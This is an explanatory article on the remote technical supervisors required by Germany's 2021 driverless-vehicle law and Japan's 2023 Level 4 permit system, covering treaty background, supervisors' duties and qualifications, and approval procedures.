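# Remote technical supervisors required by German and Japanese Level 4 driving laws

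## Before 2021: traffic law that assumed a driver

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads since 2021, and Japan since 2023. Both countries require a person to supervise the vehicle, often from a distant control room. In Germany this person is the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), and in Japan the operation supervisor (*tokutei jidō unkō shuninsha*). Lawmakers created both posts to settle who takes over the driver's legal duties when there is no driver.

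The law firm City-Yuwa Partners points out in *Autonomous Vehicles* that the driving rules in Japan's Road Traffic Act take the form of obligations on the driver. Article 70 requires the driver to work the steering wheel and brakes properly and keep to a speed that endangers nobody. Drivers must also follow a police officer's hand signals and report accidents. Software can do some of this, perhaps better than a tired person, but without a driver in the car, there is nobody for these rules to bind, and software can't be fined for breaking them.

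### Levels of automation and kinds of remote work

Both countries based their rules on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists and the human still drives. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. At Levels 3 and 4, it does so only within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

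Level 3 and Level 4 differ in what happens when the system cannot continue. In the SAE definitions that the law firm Gleiss Lutz quotes, a Level 3 system does the driving, but a human must step in properly when the system requests it. A Level 4 system can handle the situation even if the human does not respond, so within its specified operating conditions the car does not need somebody awake and ready to drive, as a Level 3 car does. Level 5 has no such conditions, and neither country's law covers it.

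A Level 4 vehicle therefore needs a minimal risk condition, a safe state that it can reach by itself, usually a stop with the hazard lights on. The German government's bill on driverless vehicles (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021) requires a vehicle to enter this condition when it meets the limits of its abilities, when a fault impairs its driving, when it comes to the edge of its approved operating area, when its radio link fails, or when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The government did not want vehicles to slam on the brakes. A vehicle should stop at the next available opportunity, with an urgency that depends on how serious the fault is.

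When a shuttle stops safely, it still has passengers inside and traffic building up behind it. Someone has to resolve this, and there are three rather different ways to do so remotely.

- **Remote monitoring** means watching. A person in a control room sees camera pictures and fault messages from a bus, and sends a mechanic when it breaks down.
- **Remote assistance** means advising or permitting a manoeuvre. A bus is stuck behind a delivery van and could get past only by crossing a solid line. The person in the control room permits it, and the bus steers itself around the van.
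- **Remote driving** means steering and braking from afar. The same person takes hold of a wheel and pedals in the control room and drives the bus around the van over a video link.

Remote driving fits the old law best, since there is still a driver, only in another building. Remote assistance fits much less easily, because the human contributes a decision and the software does the driving. German officials chose remote assistance. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport on how the law was built, lists "No driver" and "No remote driving" among the starting points.

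In the ethics of machines, a responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. This could happen with a driverless car if the passenger was reading, the programmers could not have foreseen the situation, and the person in the control room had no reason to look. Insurance may still pay the victim, but that does not settle who, if anyone, was to blame.

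### Two treaties with a driver in them

International traffic treaties limited how Germany and Japan could answer the question. Germany belongs to the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), in force since May 1977. Japan belongs to the older Geneva Convention of 1949 but not to the Vienna one.

The two treaties have nearly the same rules on drivers. Article 8 of the Geneva text, which Britain printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1958), requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 10 adds that the driver must always have the vehicle's speed under control. Article 4 defines a "driver" as anyone who drives a vehicle, guides draught animals or herds along a road, or is "in actual physical control" of them. These articles don't require the driver to be inside the vehicle,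 and a herdsman walking beside his cattle counts as a driver. This leaves some room for a remote driver, but much less for having no driver.

The Vienna Convention also requires constant control, in its own Article 8. In *Fast and Furious*, a study of the German legislation, Gasparinetti (2022) also quotes Article 13, which requires the driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances" and be able to perform every manoeuvre required. He reads these provisions as ruling out handing the driving to a machine. Cruise control and lane warnings were acceptable because they only helped a person who remained in charge.

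An amendment loosened this in March 2016 by adding paragraph 5bis to Article 8. Systems that influence how a vehicle drives now count as compatible with the duty of control if they meet international technical rules for vehicles. Other systems also qualify if the driver can override them or switch them off, so the paragraph still assumes a driver. Gasparinetti thinks the amendment opened the way to Levels 3 and 4 but not to Level 5, because the convention still requires a driver who keeps control. He notes that not all scholars agree.

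### Laws that let the driver look away

Germany soon amended its Road Traffic Act. The amendment took effect on 21 June 2017 and covered both "highly automated" functions (Level 3) and "fully automated" ones (Level 4). While such a function is active, the person in the driver's seat may turn away from the road. The German government later described this as the law's main purpose in its official evaluation, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). Before the amendment, it was unclear whether a driver who trusted the system and looked away was negligent. The amendment established that the driver was not negligent if certain conditions were met.

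The conditions required drivers to stay alert enough to take back control, and to do so "without culpable hesitation" when the system prompted them. Drivers also had to take over unprompted if obvious circumstances showed that the system was no longer working within its intended use. The system had to let them override it or switch it off at any time.

The 2017 law did not distinguish between the two levels, which Gleiss Lutz considered practical. As a result, the user of a Level 4 system had a duty to respond and the driver's seat still could not be empty, even though a Level 4 system by definition does not depend on a human response.

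The law had little practical effect at first. By April 2021, according to the federal government's evaluation, the authorities had admitted no vehicles to the road under it, and the government knew of no application for a type approval. One likely reason is that carmakers had no international technical standard to build to until January 2021, when the first came into force, for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Organisers could test vehicles meant to run without any driver, but they needed an accompanying person ready to intervene at any moment and exemptions from every German state whose roads they used.

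Japan's parliament took the same step in May 2019 by amending two statutes, with effect from April 2020. The Road Transport Vehicle Act now covers the driving system as equipment that must meet safety standards and may run only under stated conditions of place, weather and speed. The Road Traffic Act covers the driver, who may make calls or watch videos while the system drives, as long as the vehicle is in good repair, the conditions are met and the driver can take over in an emergency. According to City-Yuwa Partners, drivers may not drink alcohol or move the seat out of reach of the controls. Deliberately using the system outside its conditions is punishable by up to three months in prison. The vehicle must also carry a device that records when the system was operating, and the owner must keep the records for six months.

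The first car sold under these rules, a Honda that went on sale in March 2021, could drive itself only on expressways with a median strip, in congested or nearly congested traffic and in good weather. The system could start only when the car was moving at under 30 km/h, and it then worked up to about 50 km/h. Level 4 vehicles were still confined to tests, and the testers needed special permission from the police.

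### Three carts and one operator in Eiheiji

Japan went further than Germany by allowing the driver to be outside the vehicle. Its safety standards had assumed that the driver of a test vehicle would be on board. In February 2017 the transport ministry began to grant exemptions so that operators could test remotely controlled vehicles on public roads with no driver's seat and no one on board.

The best-known result is a cart service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. AIST, a national research institute, fitted Yamaha Motor electric carts with sensors and automatic driving equipment. The motive was largely economic, with project slides hosted by the International Energy Agency (IEA) citing labour costs and a shortage of drivers. Remote operation saves no labour if each cart needs its own operator, so the project tried early on to give one person several carts. In November 2018 a single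 remote driver was monitoring and operating two. Kato (2021), reporting on the trial for AIST, counted 1,654 passengers over 100 days, or about 17 a day, and gave the next aim as three or more carts per operator.

In March 2021 the transport ministry approved the carts as Level 3 vehicles, and one operator now handled three of them with nobody driving on board. *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving*, by the ministry official Tada, describes a route of about two kilometres along a disused railway line, reserved for cyclists and pedestrians. The carts followed an electromagnetic wire in the ground at no more than 12 km/h, and could not run on ice. They detected people, bicycles and obstacles by themselves. At that speed a cart covers a little over three metres a second, so there is usually time to stop and consult the operator. These conditions made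 the operator's job much easier, so the arrangement is weak evidence for what one person could manage on a city street.

The Level 3 service in Eiheiji still met the legal assumption that every vehicle has a driver. A Level 3 system may rely on a driver to take over when needed, and in Eiheiji that driver was the operator in the control room, who had to be able to take over any of the three carts. One person was therefore the driver of three vehicles at once, which the delegates in Geneva in 1949 presumably did not foresee. A Level 4 service started in the town only after a new kind of permit allowed vehicles to run without a driver. It began in May 2023, according to the economy ministry, METI (2023).

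### The off-switch outside the vehicle

Germany arrived at the idea of a person outside the vehicle by a different route, through a United Nations committee. The committee, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), oversees the road traffic conventions. In September 2018 it adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. Digital Watch's *Resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles* (2018) describes it as guidance for the parties to both conventions, so it covered Japan as well as Germany. CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, noted in *UNECE adopted resolution on the deployment of automated vehicles in road traffic* that the resolution's definitions allow for vehicles that operate without any need for human intervention.

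The German government considered deactivation the important part of the resolution. It interpreted the resolution to mean that driverless vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 are compatible with both conventions if a person can deactivate the driving system, either from inside the vehicle or from any distance outside it. The system and its users must also meet the resolution's other recommendations.

The German government built its 2021 bill on this reading. It reasoned that the driver of an ordinary car guarantees that somebody can stop the vehicle if necessary, and that the Vienna Convention still requires at least this guarantee when there is no driver. The law therefore had to give someone else the power to stop the vehicle. The bill chose the technical supervisor, who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and can also release manoeuvres for it. The government insisted that the supervisor be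 a natural person because it feared that, if a company or other institution held the role, internal organisation might interfere with the duties. Three years later, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport gave the same account of the role's origin and added that the supervisor is not a substitute for the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly.

*Völker- und europarechtliche Vorgaben für das automatisierte Fahren* (2020), published in July of that year by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, concluded that the use of autonomous systems would require a further revision of the Vienna Convention. The government went ahead without one, relying on a non-binding resolution. A further amendment to the convention, written with driverless vehicles in mind, took effect in July 2022, a year after the German act. The treaty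 argument also explains only part of the supervisor's job. On the government's reading, the resolution's point about deactivation is satisfied if a person can switch the system off. Having the same person decide whether a stranded bus may cross a solid line looks more like a German choice.

European Union law was a second obstacle, because the EU's rules for approving vehicle types were also written for vehicles with a driver, with requirements for the driver's seat, field of view and protection in a crash. The Bundesregierung argued that a driverless shuttle might not be a motor vehicle under those rules, but a legally distinct "robot". On that view, the EU had left a gap that Germany could fill with national approvals valid only in Germany. The government meant this as a stopgap until common rules arrived. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations did not adopt global safety requirements for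 automated driving systems until June 2026 (UN News, 2026).

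## Germany, 2021 and 2022: what the technical supervisor must do

The German act came into force in July 2021, according to the law firm Luther, and added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG). Its wording differs in places from the government's bill. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) contains the changes that parliament's transport committee made on 19 May 2021, several of which affect the supervisor's job. The Act outlines the supervisor's duties. The details, including who is qualified, are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), an ordinance in force since 1 July 2022.

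An act of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance but changed nothing for supervisors in regular service, because it left sections 13 and 14, which cover the keeper and the supervisor, as they were. The act's main aims were digital driver and vehicle papers and digital parking control, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026). Only Article 8 concerns driverless vehicles. As set out in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), it amends section 16 of the ordinance, on permits for test vehicles. It simplifies the description of testing and rewrites the list of rules from which the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) may exempt a test vehicle.

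### Vehicle, operating area, registration

A driverless vehicle needs three approvals before it can enter regular service, and they have to come in a fixed order.

The manufacturer first applies to the KBA for an operating permit (*Betriebserlaubnis*) for the vehicle. The application includes an operating manual, a safety concept, an IT security plan and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA picks scenarios from the catalogue and tests the vehicle in real traffic, as well as in simulations and on a test track. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than vehicles with human drivers. A permit from another country in the European Economic Area also counts if the KBA finds that the foreign authority tested to an equivalent standard.

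The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own account, then chooses an operating area and asks the responsible state authority to approve it. On federal motorways, a federal company decides instead. The keeper submits a digital map of the routes and describes the purpose and conditions of the service. The authority must find that the vehicle can handle these roads by itself, that the roads meet the vehicle's technical needs, and that the service won't put lives at significantly greater risk than ordinary local traffic does. It can also ban passengers and goods for an initial period.

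The German government reasoned that a vehicle does not have to be able to drive on every road in Germany, and that places where it cannot follow the traffic rules are excluded from its operating area. The government gave level crossings without barriers and junctions with farm and forest tracks as examples.

The supervisor first matters at this second stage. The keeper must prove that somebody can deactivate the driving function and release manoeuvres at any time and anywhere in the area, and declare that the staff and equipment meet the ordinance's requirements. If either condition later fails, the authority must revoke the approval. An objection or lawsuit does not suspend the revocation, so the vehicle stays off the road during the dispute.

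The last step is registration, which requires the vehicle permit, the area approval and proof of liability insurance. The registration office enters the area approval in the vehicle's registration certificate. If the area approval lapses, the vehicle no longer qualifies for registration, and the keeper must have it taken out of service without delay.

### Two powers and four duties

Section 1d of the Act defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres, the same two powers as in the bill. The definition does not include steering or braking. It also does not mention a control room, which the federal government gave only as an example of where the supervisor might sit.

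Section 1f then gives the supervisor four duties:

1. To assess an alternative manoeuvre and release the vehicle for it as soon as the vehicle signals one, if the vehicle's data allow the supervisor to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.
2. To deactivate the driving function without delay as soon as the vehicle signals the need for it.
3. To evaluate the signals with which the vehicle reports its own condition, and to start any measures that traffic safety requires.
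4. To contact the passengers without delay when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, and to start the necessary measures for traffic safety.

The first duty is stricter than in the government's bill. The bill required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre once the vehicle had signalled it and the data made a judgement possible, which, read literally, came close to an obligation to approve it. According to the text the Bundestag printed, the transport committee added "assess" and the condition about road safety, so a supervisor who thinks a manoeuvre is dangerous now has to withhold the release.

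A supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the second duty requires it only after a signal from the vehicle. Suppose a supervisor happens to see on camera that the shuttle is heading for a hole in the road that its sensors have missed. The supervisor has the power to stop it, but the second duty does not literally cover the case. The general law of negligence may well require the supervisor to act.

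When deactivated, the vehicle puts itself into the minimal risk condition, which under the committee's fuller definition means a stop in the safest possible place. The committee also gave passengers access to the off-switch, so they too can stop a shuttle, but they cannot release manoeuvres.

The supervisor's third duty is to interpret the vehicle's reports of impaired equipment and decide what else must be done, such as sending a mechanic or warning the passengers that the journey is over. The vehicle must monitor its own equipment continuously and report any impairment to the supervisor without delay.

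The fourth duty applies whether the supervisor ordered the stop or the vehicle stopped on its own. According to the bill's explanation, the supervisor tells the passengers what has happened and how to behave, makes an emergency call if necessary, and speaks to other road users or the emergency services. The supervisor must also make sure the vehicle does not become an obstacle. A person in a distant control room cannot put out a warning triangle or push a shuttle to the kerb, so the Act requires the supervisor to "initiate" (*einleiten*) such measures, which could include sending somebody else.

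### A shuttle behind a parked lorry

The government's reasoning includes the example of a stationary obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. For instance, a driverless shuttle carrying six passengers might come up behind a parked lorry.

A human driver would check for oncoming traffic, cross the line and carry on. The German government wanted driverless vehicles to obey all traffic rules, partly because it expected this to reduce accidents. It also assumed that early systems would be bad at judging when to cross a line that drivers normally may not cross. The shuttle therefore has to stop and enter the minimal risk condition.

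The shuttle must then alert the supervisor with a visible, audible or otherwise noticeable signal, early enough to leave time for a decision. It must propose one or more manoeuvres, in this case passing the lorry on the left, and send enough data for the supervisor to judge the situation. Neither the Act nor the ordinance specifies the number of cameras, the sharpness of the picture or the acceptable delay. If the picture shows the back of the lorry but not the oncoming lane, the supervisor cannot judge the situation, and the condition for releasing the manoeuvre is not met.

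If the system cannot resolve a situation by itself and has no manoeuvre to propose, section 1e(3) allows the vehicle to request one from the supervisor and then carry it out. This is still remote assistance rather than remote driving. For example, the supervisor might tell the shuttle to pass the lorry and return to its lane after 20 metres.

Because the shuttle is in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers before it moves, even if only to say that they will be moving again shortly. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr also requires the supervisor to establish what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and to document the result. The supervisor must complete this inquiry before ending the stop. With a parked lorry this need not take long, but every such stop requires the paperwork, which could add up on a street with many delivery vans.

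The supervisor then judges whether passing the lorry is acceptable here, despite a general rule against it, and whether it would endanger anyone. If passing is acceptable and safe, the supervisor releases the manoeuvre.

Before carrying out a manoeuvre the supervisor has released, the shuttle must check it against the traffic around it, and it must not proceed if this would endanger other road users or bystanders. If a cyclist comes the other way just after the release, the shuttle stays where it is. The same applies to a manoeuvre the supervisor has devised. The ordinance leaves it to the driving system to carry out the manoeuvre safely or decide not to, and gives the supervisor no means of overruling it from the control room. Passengers may therefore have to wait even though the supervisor has looked at the road and found it clear. This arrangement makes sense because the supervisor sees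 the street over a radio link with some delay, while the shuttle's sensors detect the traffic directly.

If nobody answers, the shuttle stays stopped. The law sets no response time in seconds or minutes. For vehicles without a steering wheel and pedals, the ordinance lets only the supervisor end the minimal risk condition. Read literally, this means the shuttle has to wait even if the lorry driver returns and drives off. A supervisor who ignores the signal breaches the duty in section 1f, and a keeper who cannot guarantee that someone will answer risks losing the area approval.

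The ordinance makes an exception when the stopped vehicle is itself a danger or an obstruction. The vehicle must then be removed from the road without delay, and the supervisor carries out the inquiry afterwards from the recorded driving data. The provision does not specify who must remove the vehicle. In practice, the keeper will need a recovery crew within reach.

A failed radio link has much the same result. The Act requires connections that are sufficiently stable and protected against unauthorised access, and the German federal government expected a second connection in case one drops out. Losing the connection or detecting an intruder on it triggers the minimal risk condition, but a shuttle waiting behind the lorry has already stopped. If the link fails while the shuttle is passing the lorry in the oncoming lane, the shuttle presumably has to finish the manoeuvre first, because it must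 stop in the safest possible place. The Act has no explicit rule for this. The supervisor can no longer help, and cannot reach the passengers without a separate telephone line.

If the shuttle instead stopped because of a defect, such as a broken sensor, the supervisor cannot release it to drive on. Somebody has to drive it manually until the defect is repaired, and the ordinance does not permit this from a control room. A person may steer from outside the vehicle only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away. At higher speeds, someone must sit in a driver's seat in the vehicle. The ordinance assigns this task to the technical supervisor, but an assistant with the right driving licence may do it. Even when the supervisor works remotely, someone must therefore be able to get to the vehicle.

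The Bundesregierung also intended the release for other situations. A vehicle might face a faulty traffic light stuck on red, or it might have stopped on the hard shoulder and need to roll slowly to the next lay-by so that passengers can get out. In all these cases the vehicle is standing safely and the supervisor has time to think. The government expressly excluded sudden events, such as a child running into the road, from the supervisor's tasks. The vehicle has to react to those by itself.

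### Ready at all times, but not watching at all times

Under the Act's technical requirements, a vehicle qualifies only if it can handle the driving in its operating area without a driver's intervention or permanent monitoring by the supervisor. The supervisor therefore need not watch the vehicle constantly, and an operator cannot make up for a weak driving system by having someone do so.

The German government described the supervisor's task as an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly a check that responds to evident signs of a problem. The supervisor must have equipment that draws attention to a vehicle in need of a decision. Between signals, the supervisor may do other things but must always be ready to deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle signals for it. Under the ordinance, too, interaction with the supervisor is expected only in exceptional situations. The government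 was therefore willing to let one person supervise several vehicles, provided that person could still perform the duties for each. Neither the Act nor the ordinance sets a maximum number of vehicles.

Section 1i sets quite different rules for test vehicles. They must be monitored permanently, and for autonomous functions a technical supervisor must be present on site. It must be possible to override the system, not just deactivate it, and according to the bill's explanation this must be done on site rather than remotely. In return, the manufacturer can test without an approved operating area. The title "technical supervisor" covers both a safety attendant beside a prototype and a person in a control room who may receive no messages from a vehicle for hours.

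The arrangement for regular service depends heavily on the vehicle detecting its own problems. It can easily report a blocked lane or a dead sensor, but mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post is much harder to report because the system detects nothing wrong. In that case it sends no signal, and the supervisor has no duty to be watching. The ordinance tries to address such errors before the vehicle enters service, through the manufacturer's hazard analysis and the KBA's tests. Once the shuttle is on the road, passengers may be best placed to notice an error, and they can at least stop the vehicle.

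### The keeper's and the manufacturer's share

A conventional driver has many duties unrelated to steering, such as checking the tyres, securing the load and making sure that children wear seat belts. The driving system takes over the rules about driving, and the keeper must arrange for the rest. The keeper is fairly free to choose how. The German government mentioned passing duties to the passengers, the supervisor or a third party, as well as checks by the keeper. A supervisor's contract may therefore include duties beyond the four in the Act.

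Section 13 of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance sets a schedule for the keeper's general duty of maintenance. Every day before service begins, the vehicle goes on a short test drive to activate its systems, followed by a check of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors, electronics and mechanical safety systems. The vehicle needs a full inspection according to the manufacturer's manual every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months. The people responsible for this work must be master mechanics, or engineers or certified technicians with at least three years' experience in the motor vehicle field. They also need the manufacturer's training for the vehicle. The keeper must give them written instructions and keep signed reports of their work for six months.

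The keeper must also provide the supervisor with suitable rooms and IT systems, and is at fault if the supervisor has no working screen or telephone. A keeper who is a qualified natural person may act as supervisor, and any other keeper must appoint one. The government's bill had required the keeper to "fulfil" the supervisor's tasks, which a bus company could not do itself because only a natural person can be a supervisor. The Bundestag committee changed this to require the keeper to guarantee that the tasks are fulfilled. Under liability law, the keeper generally answers for the supervisor's mistakes.

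The keeper must also ensure that records are kept. Whenever the supervisor intervenes, the vehicle must record 13 kinds of data, including its position and speed, the time of each release, the delay and bandwidth of the radio link, and the commands it received from outside. It must also record these data for accidents and near-accidents, unplanned lane changes and disruptions of the service. In the lorry case, somebody could later use these records to find out when the release arrived and how good the connection was.

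The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, prove that its electronics are secure against attack and that its radio link is safe enough, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. If the manufacturer detects tampering, it must notify the authorities immediately and take countermeasures. It must also write the operating manual and offer a training course for the people who operate the vehicle.

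One purpose of the manual is to enable the supervisor to react correctly to faults. It must set out the roles, rights and duties of the people who run the vehicle and define the skills they need. Because the manufacturer also teaches the training course, it strongly influences how supervisors understand their job. Training is specific to the vehicle, so a supervisor who looks after shuttles from two manufacturers needs a course from each.

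The government expected most of the cost to fall on operators. It estimated the cost at about €10.5 million a year for commercial keepers, plus €2 million once at the start, and about €300,000 a year for manufacturers. It assumed that private individuals would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future, which seems reasonable because the vehicles need a test drive and a technical check every morning.

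### Engineers, and people who assist them

Section 14 of the ordinance sets requirements for the supervisor and separate, mostly lighter ones for the people who may assist.

| Requirement | Technical supervisor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education or experience | A degree (*Diplom-Ingenieur*, including the *FH* version, graduate engineer, bachelor's or master's) or a qualification as a state-certified technician, in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aeronautical engineering | At least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor vehicle sector |
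| Training | The manufacturer's course on the vehicle, successfully completed | The manufacturer's training at least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated malfunctions |
| Driving licence | Valid, and of the class that the vehicle requires | The same, but only for assistants who drive manually or release manoeuvres |
| Reliability | A certificate of conduct and extracts from two driver registers; more than three penalty points rule a person out | "Suitable", with no separate test in section 14 |

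A technical supervisor needs a technical qualification, either a degree or a technician's certificate, and even 30 years of driving a bus cannot replace it. A new mechanical engineering graduate with no professional experience can qualify by taking the manufacturer's course, provided they have a clean record and the right driving licence. This is a little surprising, because the supervisor's main decision may be whether a shuttle can safely pass a parked lorry, and an experienced bus driver probably knows more about that. The engineer is better prepared to interpret fault messages and decide whether a defective vehicle may continue.

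The licence requirement, by contrast, favours people with driving experience. Supervisors never have to steer in normal operation but must hold a licence for the class of vehicle they supervise, so supervising a full-size bus requires a bus licence. Probably few engineers have one.

The ordinance requires assistants to repeat their training every year and to practise handling malfunctions, but it mentions only one completed course for the supervisor. A supervisor could go for years without formal practice in handling a breakdown. Manufacturers and keepers may choose to require more, but section 14 does not oblige them to.

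### A name on file with the authority

When the keeper applies for an operating area, section 8 of the ordinance requires three documents about the technical supervisor: a certificate of conduct (*Führungszeugnis*) of the type for submission to an authority, which would reveal relevant criminal convictions; an extract from the driving licence register; and an extract from the driver fitness register. The last is required only for the supervisor, so the technical staff who maintain the vehicle have fewer documents to produce.

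A supervisor with four penalty points counts as unreliable, although a German driver does not lose the licence until eight. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr wrote that the points must be in the licence register, but Germany keeps them in the fitness register. This looks like a drafting slip. The ministry probably meant the fitness register, since an extract from that register is required.

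Section 1g of the Act allows both the KBA and the state authority to collect the supervisor's first name, surname and proof of qualification from the keeper. They must delete this data once they no longer need it, and at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of service. If the keeper adds or replaces a supervisor, it must report this without delay and submit the papers again. The authorities can therefore know at any time who is eligible to supervise a vehicle. The vehicle's data record includes the source, destination and transmission time of information sent to it, but has no field for the supervisor's name, so an investigator would need the keeper's staff rota to find out who was on duty at a particular moment.

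With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use assistants for these duties. They can talk to passengers and release manoeuvres, if they hold the right licence. In the lorry case, an experienced former bus driver could therefore look at the pictures and let the shuttle pass while the engineer whose degree is on file with the authority is busy with something else. The supervisor must document that the assistants have passed their training. A supervisor with several assistants begins to resemble a team leader.

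It is less clear whether the authority also receives papers on the assistants. Section 8 does not list them, but the duty to report "further persons" after approval refers back to the section 8 papers and seems broad enough to include assistants. Either way, the authority can ask the keeper for more information.

Neither the Act nor the ordinance mentions shifts, although a shuttle that runs from five in the morning until midnight needs more than one person. A keeper could appoint several fully qualified supervisors who relieve one another, each with a degree and a complete set of papers. Neither text rules this out, and it fits the definition of the supervisor as whoever can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres during operation.

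A keeper could also appoint a single supervisor and let assistants cover the remaining hours. This would be cheaper, and the ordinance lets assistants perform the duties. But it does not specify whether the supervisor must be on call while they do so, or whether one engineer can be responsible for a night shift while asleep. An absent supervisor with a staff of assistants would bring back some of the internal organisation that the government had wanted to keep out of the role. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the industry association Bitkom, goes further and proposes letting a company hold the post itself.

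## Japan, 2022 and 2023: the permit for driverless operation and its supervisor

Japan's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act for Level 4 vehicles in April 2022, and the amendment took effect on 1 April 2023. Since then, an operator with a permit for "specified automated operation" (*tokutei jidō unkō*) has been allowed to run a vehicle on a public road with no driver. The Act creates the permit and the duties attached to it, and its enforcement rules add details such as who may be a supervisor. The police handle applications and have explained how they interpret the Act and the rules. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a circular to officers, covers the system article by article. The National Police Agency's *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024) is a guide for applicants.

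The Japanese police asked which of a driver's duties software could perform, whereas the German government had asked who could stop a driverless vehicle. In *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, a set of National Police Agency slides, Ito (2022) sorted these duties into three groups. An approved driving system can perform routine duties, such as stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit. Other duties, such as making way for an ambulance, depend on what is happening on the spot, and the police did not expect software to manage them alone. The third group, which includes calling for help after an accident, is not part of driving, so a driving system does not do it.

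Under the amendment, the vehicle follows the routine rules, and the operator must have people ready for everything else. Most of the Japanese supervisor's duties therefore begin after the vehicle has stopped.

### Operating a vehicle without driving it

The Act excludes specified automated operation from its definition of "driving". To qualify, the vehicle must be able to stop itself immediately and safely when it is no longer in good repair or its approved conditions no longer hold. This automatic stop is the Japanese version of the minimal risk condition.

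The exclusion does not apply if somebody operates the vehicle's controls in response to the road and the traffic. That person is driving and has all the duties of a driver, whether they sit in the vehicle or in an office. According to Kagoshima Prefectural Police, this includes a person who never touches the controls but whose job is to do so if necessary. A test run with a safety driver who can take over at any moment is therefore ordinary driving and does not need the new permit.

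The operator in Eiheiji's control room counted as the driver of the three Level 3 carts. Under the 2022 amendment, someone could work in the same room with the same screens without counting as a driver, as long as the job does not include taking over a moving cart.

The permit is meant for transport services. When the amendment took effect, Jiji Press's *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023) reported that private cars were outside its scope and that the expected use was passenger services on fixed routes in places such as depopulated areas. A private car owner would also find it hard to meet one of the permit's conditions, which is a benefit to local residents.

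### The ministry approves the vehicle, the commission permits the service

An operator needs decisions from two authorities. One of them, the transport ministry, examines the vehicle under the Road Transport Vehicle Act. The law defines the driving system as one that replaces all of the driver's ability to perceive, predict, judge and operate when used under conditions that the transport minister sets, according to IATSS's summary of Japan's traffic laws, *自動車の安全運転を確保するための法体系*. The ministry had no technical standards for Level 4 systems until January 2023, according to City-Yuwa Partners. Its standards now separate these systems from Level 3 ones.

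The prefecture's public safety commission, which supervises the local police, decides whether to permit the service. An operator whose route crosses a prefectural border needs a permit from each prefecture's commission. The permit does not cover everything the operator might do with the vehicle. For instance, staff who want to drive it remotely after it has stopped may need a separate permit for unusual use of the road.

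The application contains an operation plan, and the police want it to be specific. They reject "daytime" as a description of the operating hours and "luggage" as a description of the load. The plan must contain:

- the vehicles and the conditions under which their driving systems may run
- the route, marked on a map or described just as exactly, and the days and hours of service
- the passengers or goods that the service will carry
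- the weather and any road features that the service depends on, such as a guide wire under the surface
- the likely effect on other traffic, including while a stopped vehicle waits for staff to reach it
- the address of the monitoring site, down to the room number, and its telephone number
- the content and method of staff training, and how the operator will appoint supervisors and responders
- the people, equipment and procedures for each duty under the Act

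The commission then applies five tests. The vehicle must be capable of driverless operation, and the planned service must stay within the vehicle's approved conditions. The commission must expect the operator and its staff to carry out their duties smoothly and reliably. The service must not be likely to seriously disrupt other traffic. It must also carry people or goods in a way that improves the convenience or welfare of local residents.

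The commission applies the two tests about the vehicle mostly by comparing documents. It checks the plan against the ministry's document on the vehicle's conditions, and it must ask the transport minister or a regional transport office for an opinion. If the operator has added a driving system to an existing vehicle, the documents may not show whether the system is installed, so the police ask for photographs of the equipment.

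The disruption test covers behaviour that is safe but still a nuisance, such as stopping very often, standing in the road for a long time or driving far below the speed limit. A slow bus can still pass the test if people would normally tolerate the disruption. According to Kagoshima Prefectural Police, the criterion of benefit to residents exists because some disruption will remain, and the people who put up with it should get something in return, such as a bus service or visits from a mobile clinic.

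The commission must consult the mayor of every municipality along the route on that last test. It weighs a mayor's objection with everything else, so a mayor cannot veto the service. The commission may also consult the prefectural governor, the road authority, academics, residents' associations or the local chamber of commerce. Consulting the road authority matters most where vehicles follow a buried wire, because the operator needs notice before anyone digs it up.

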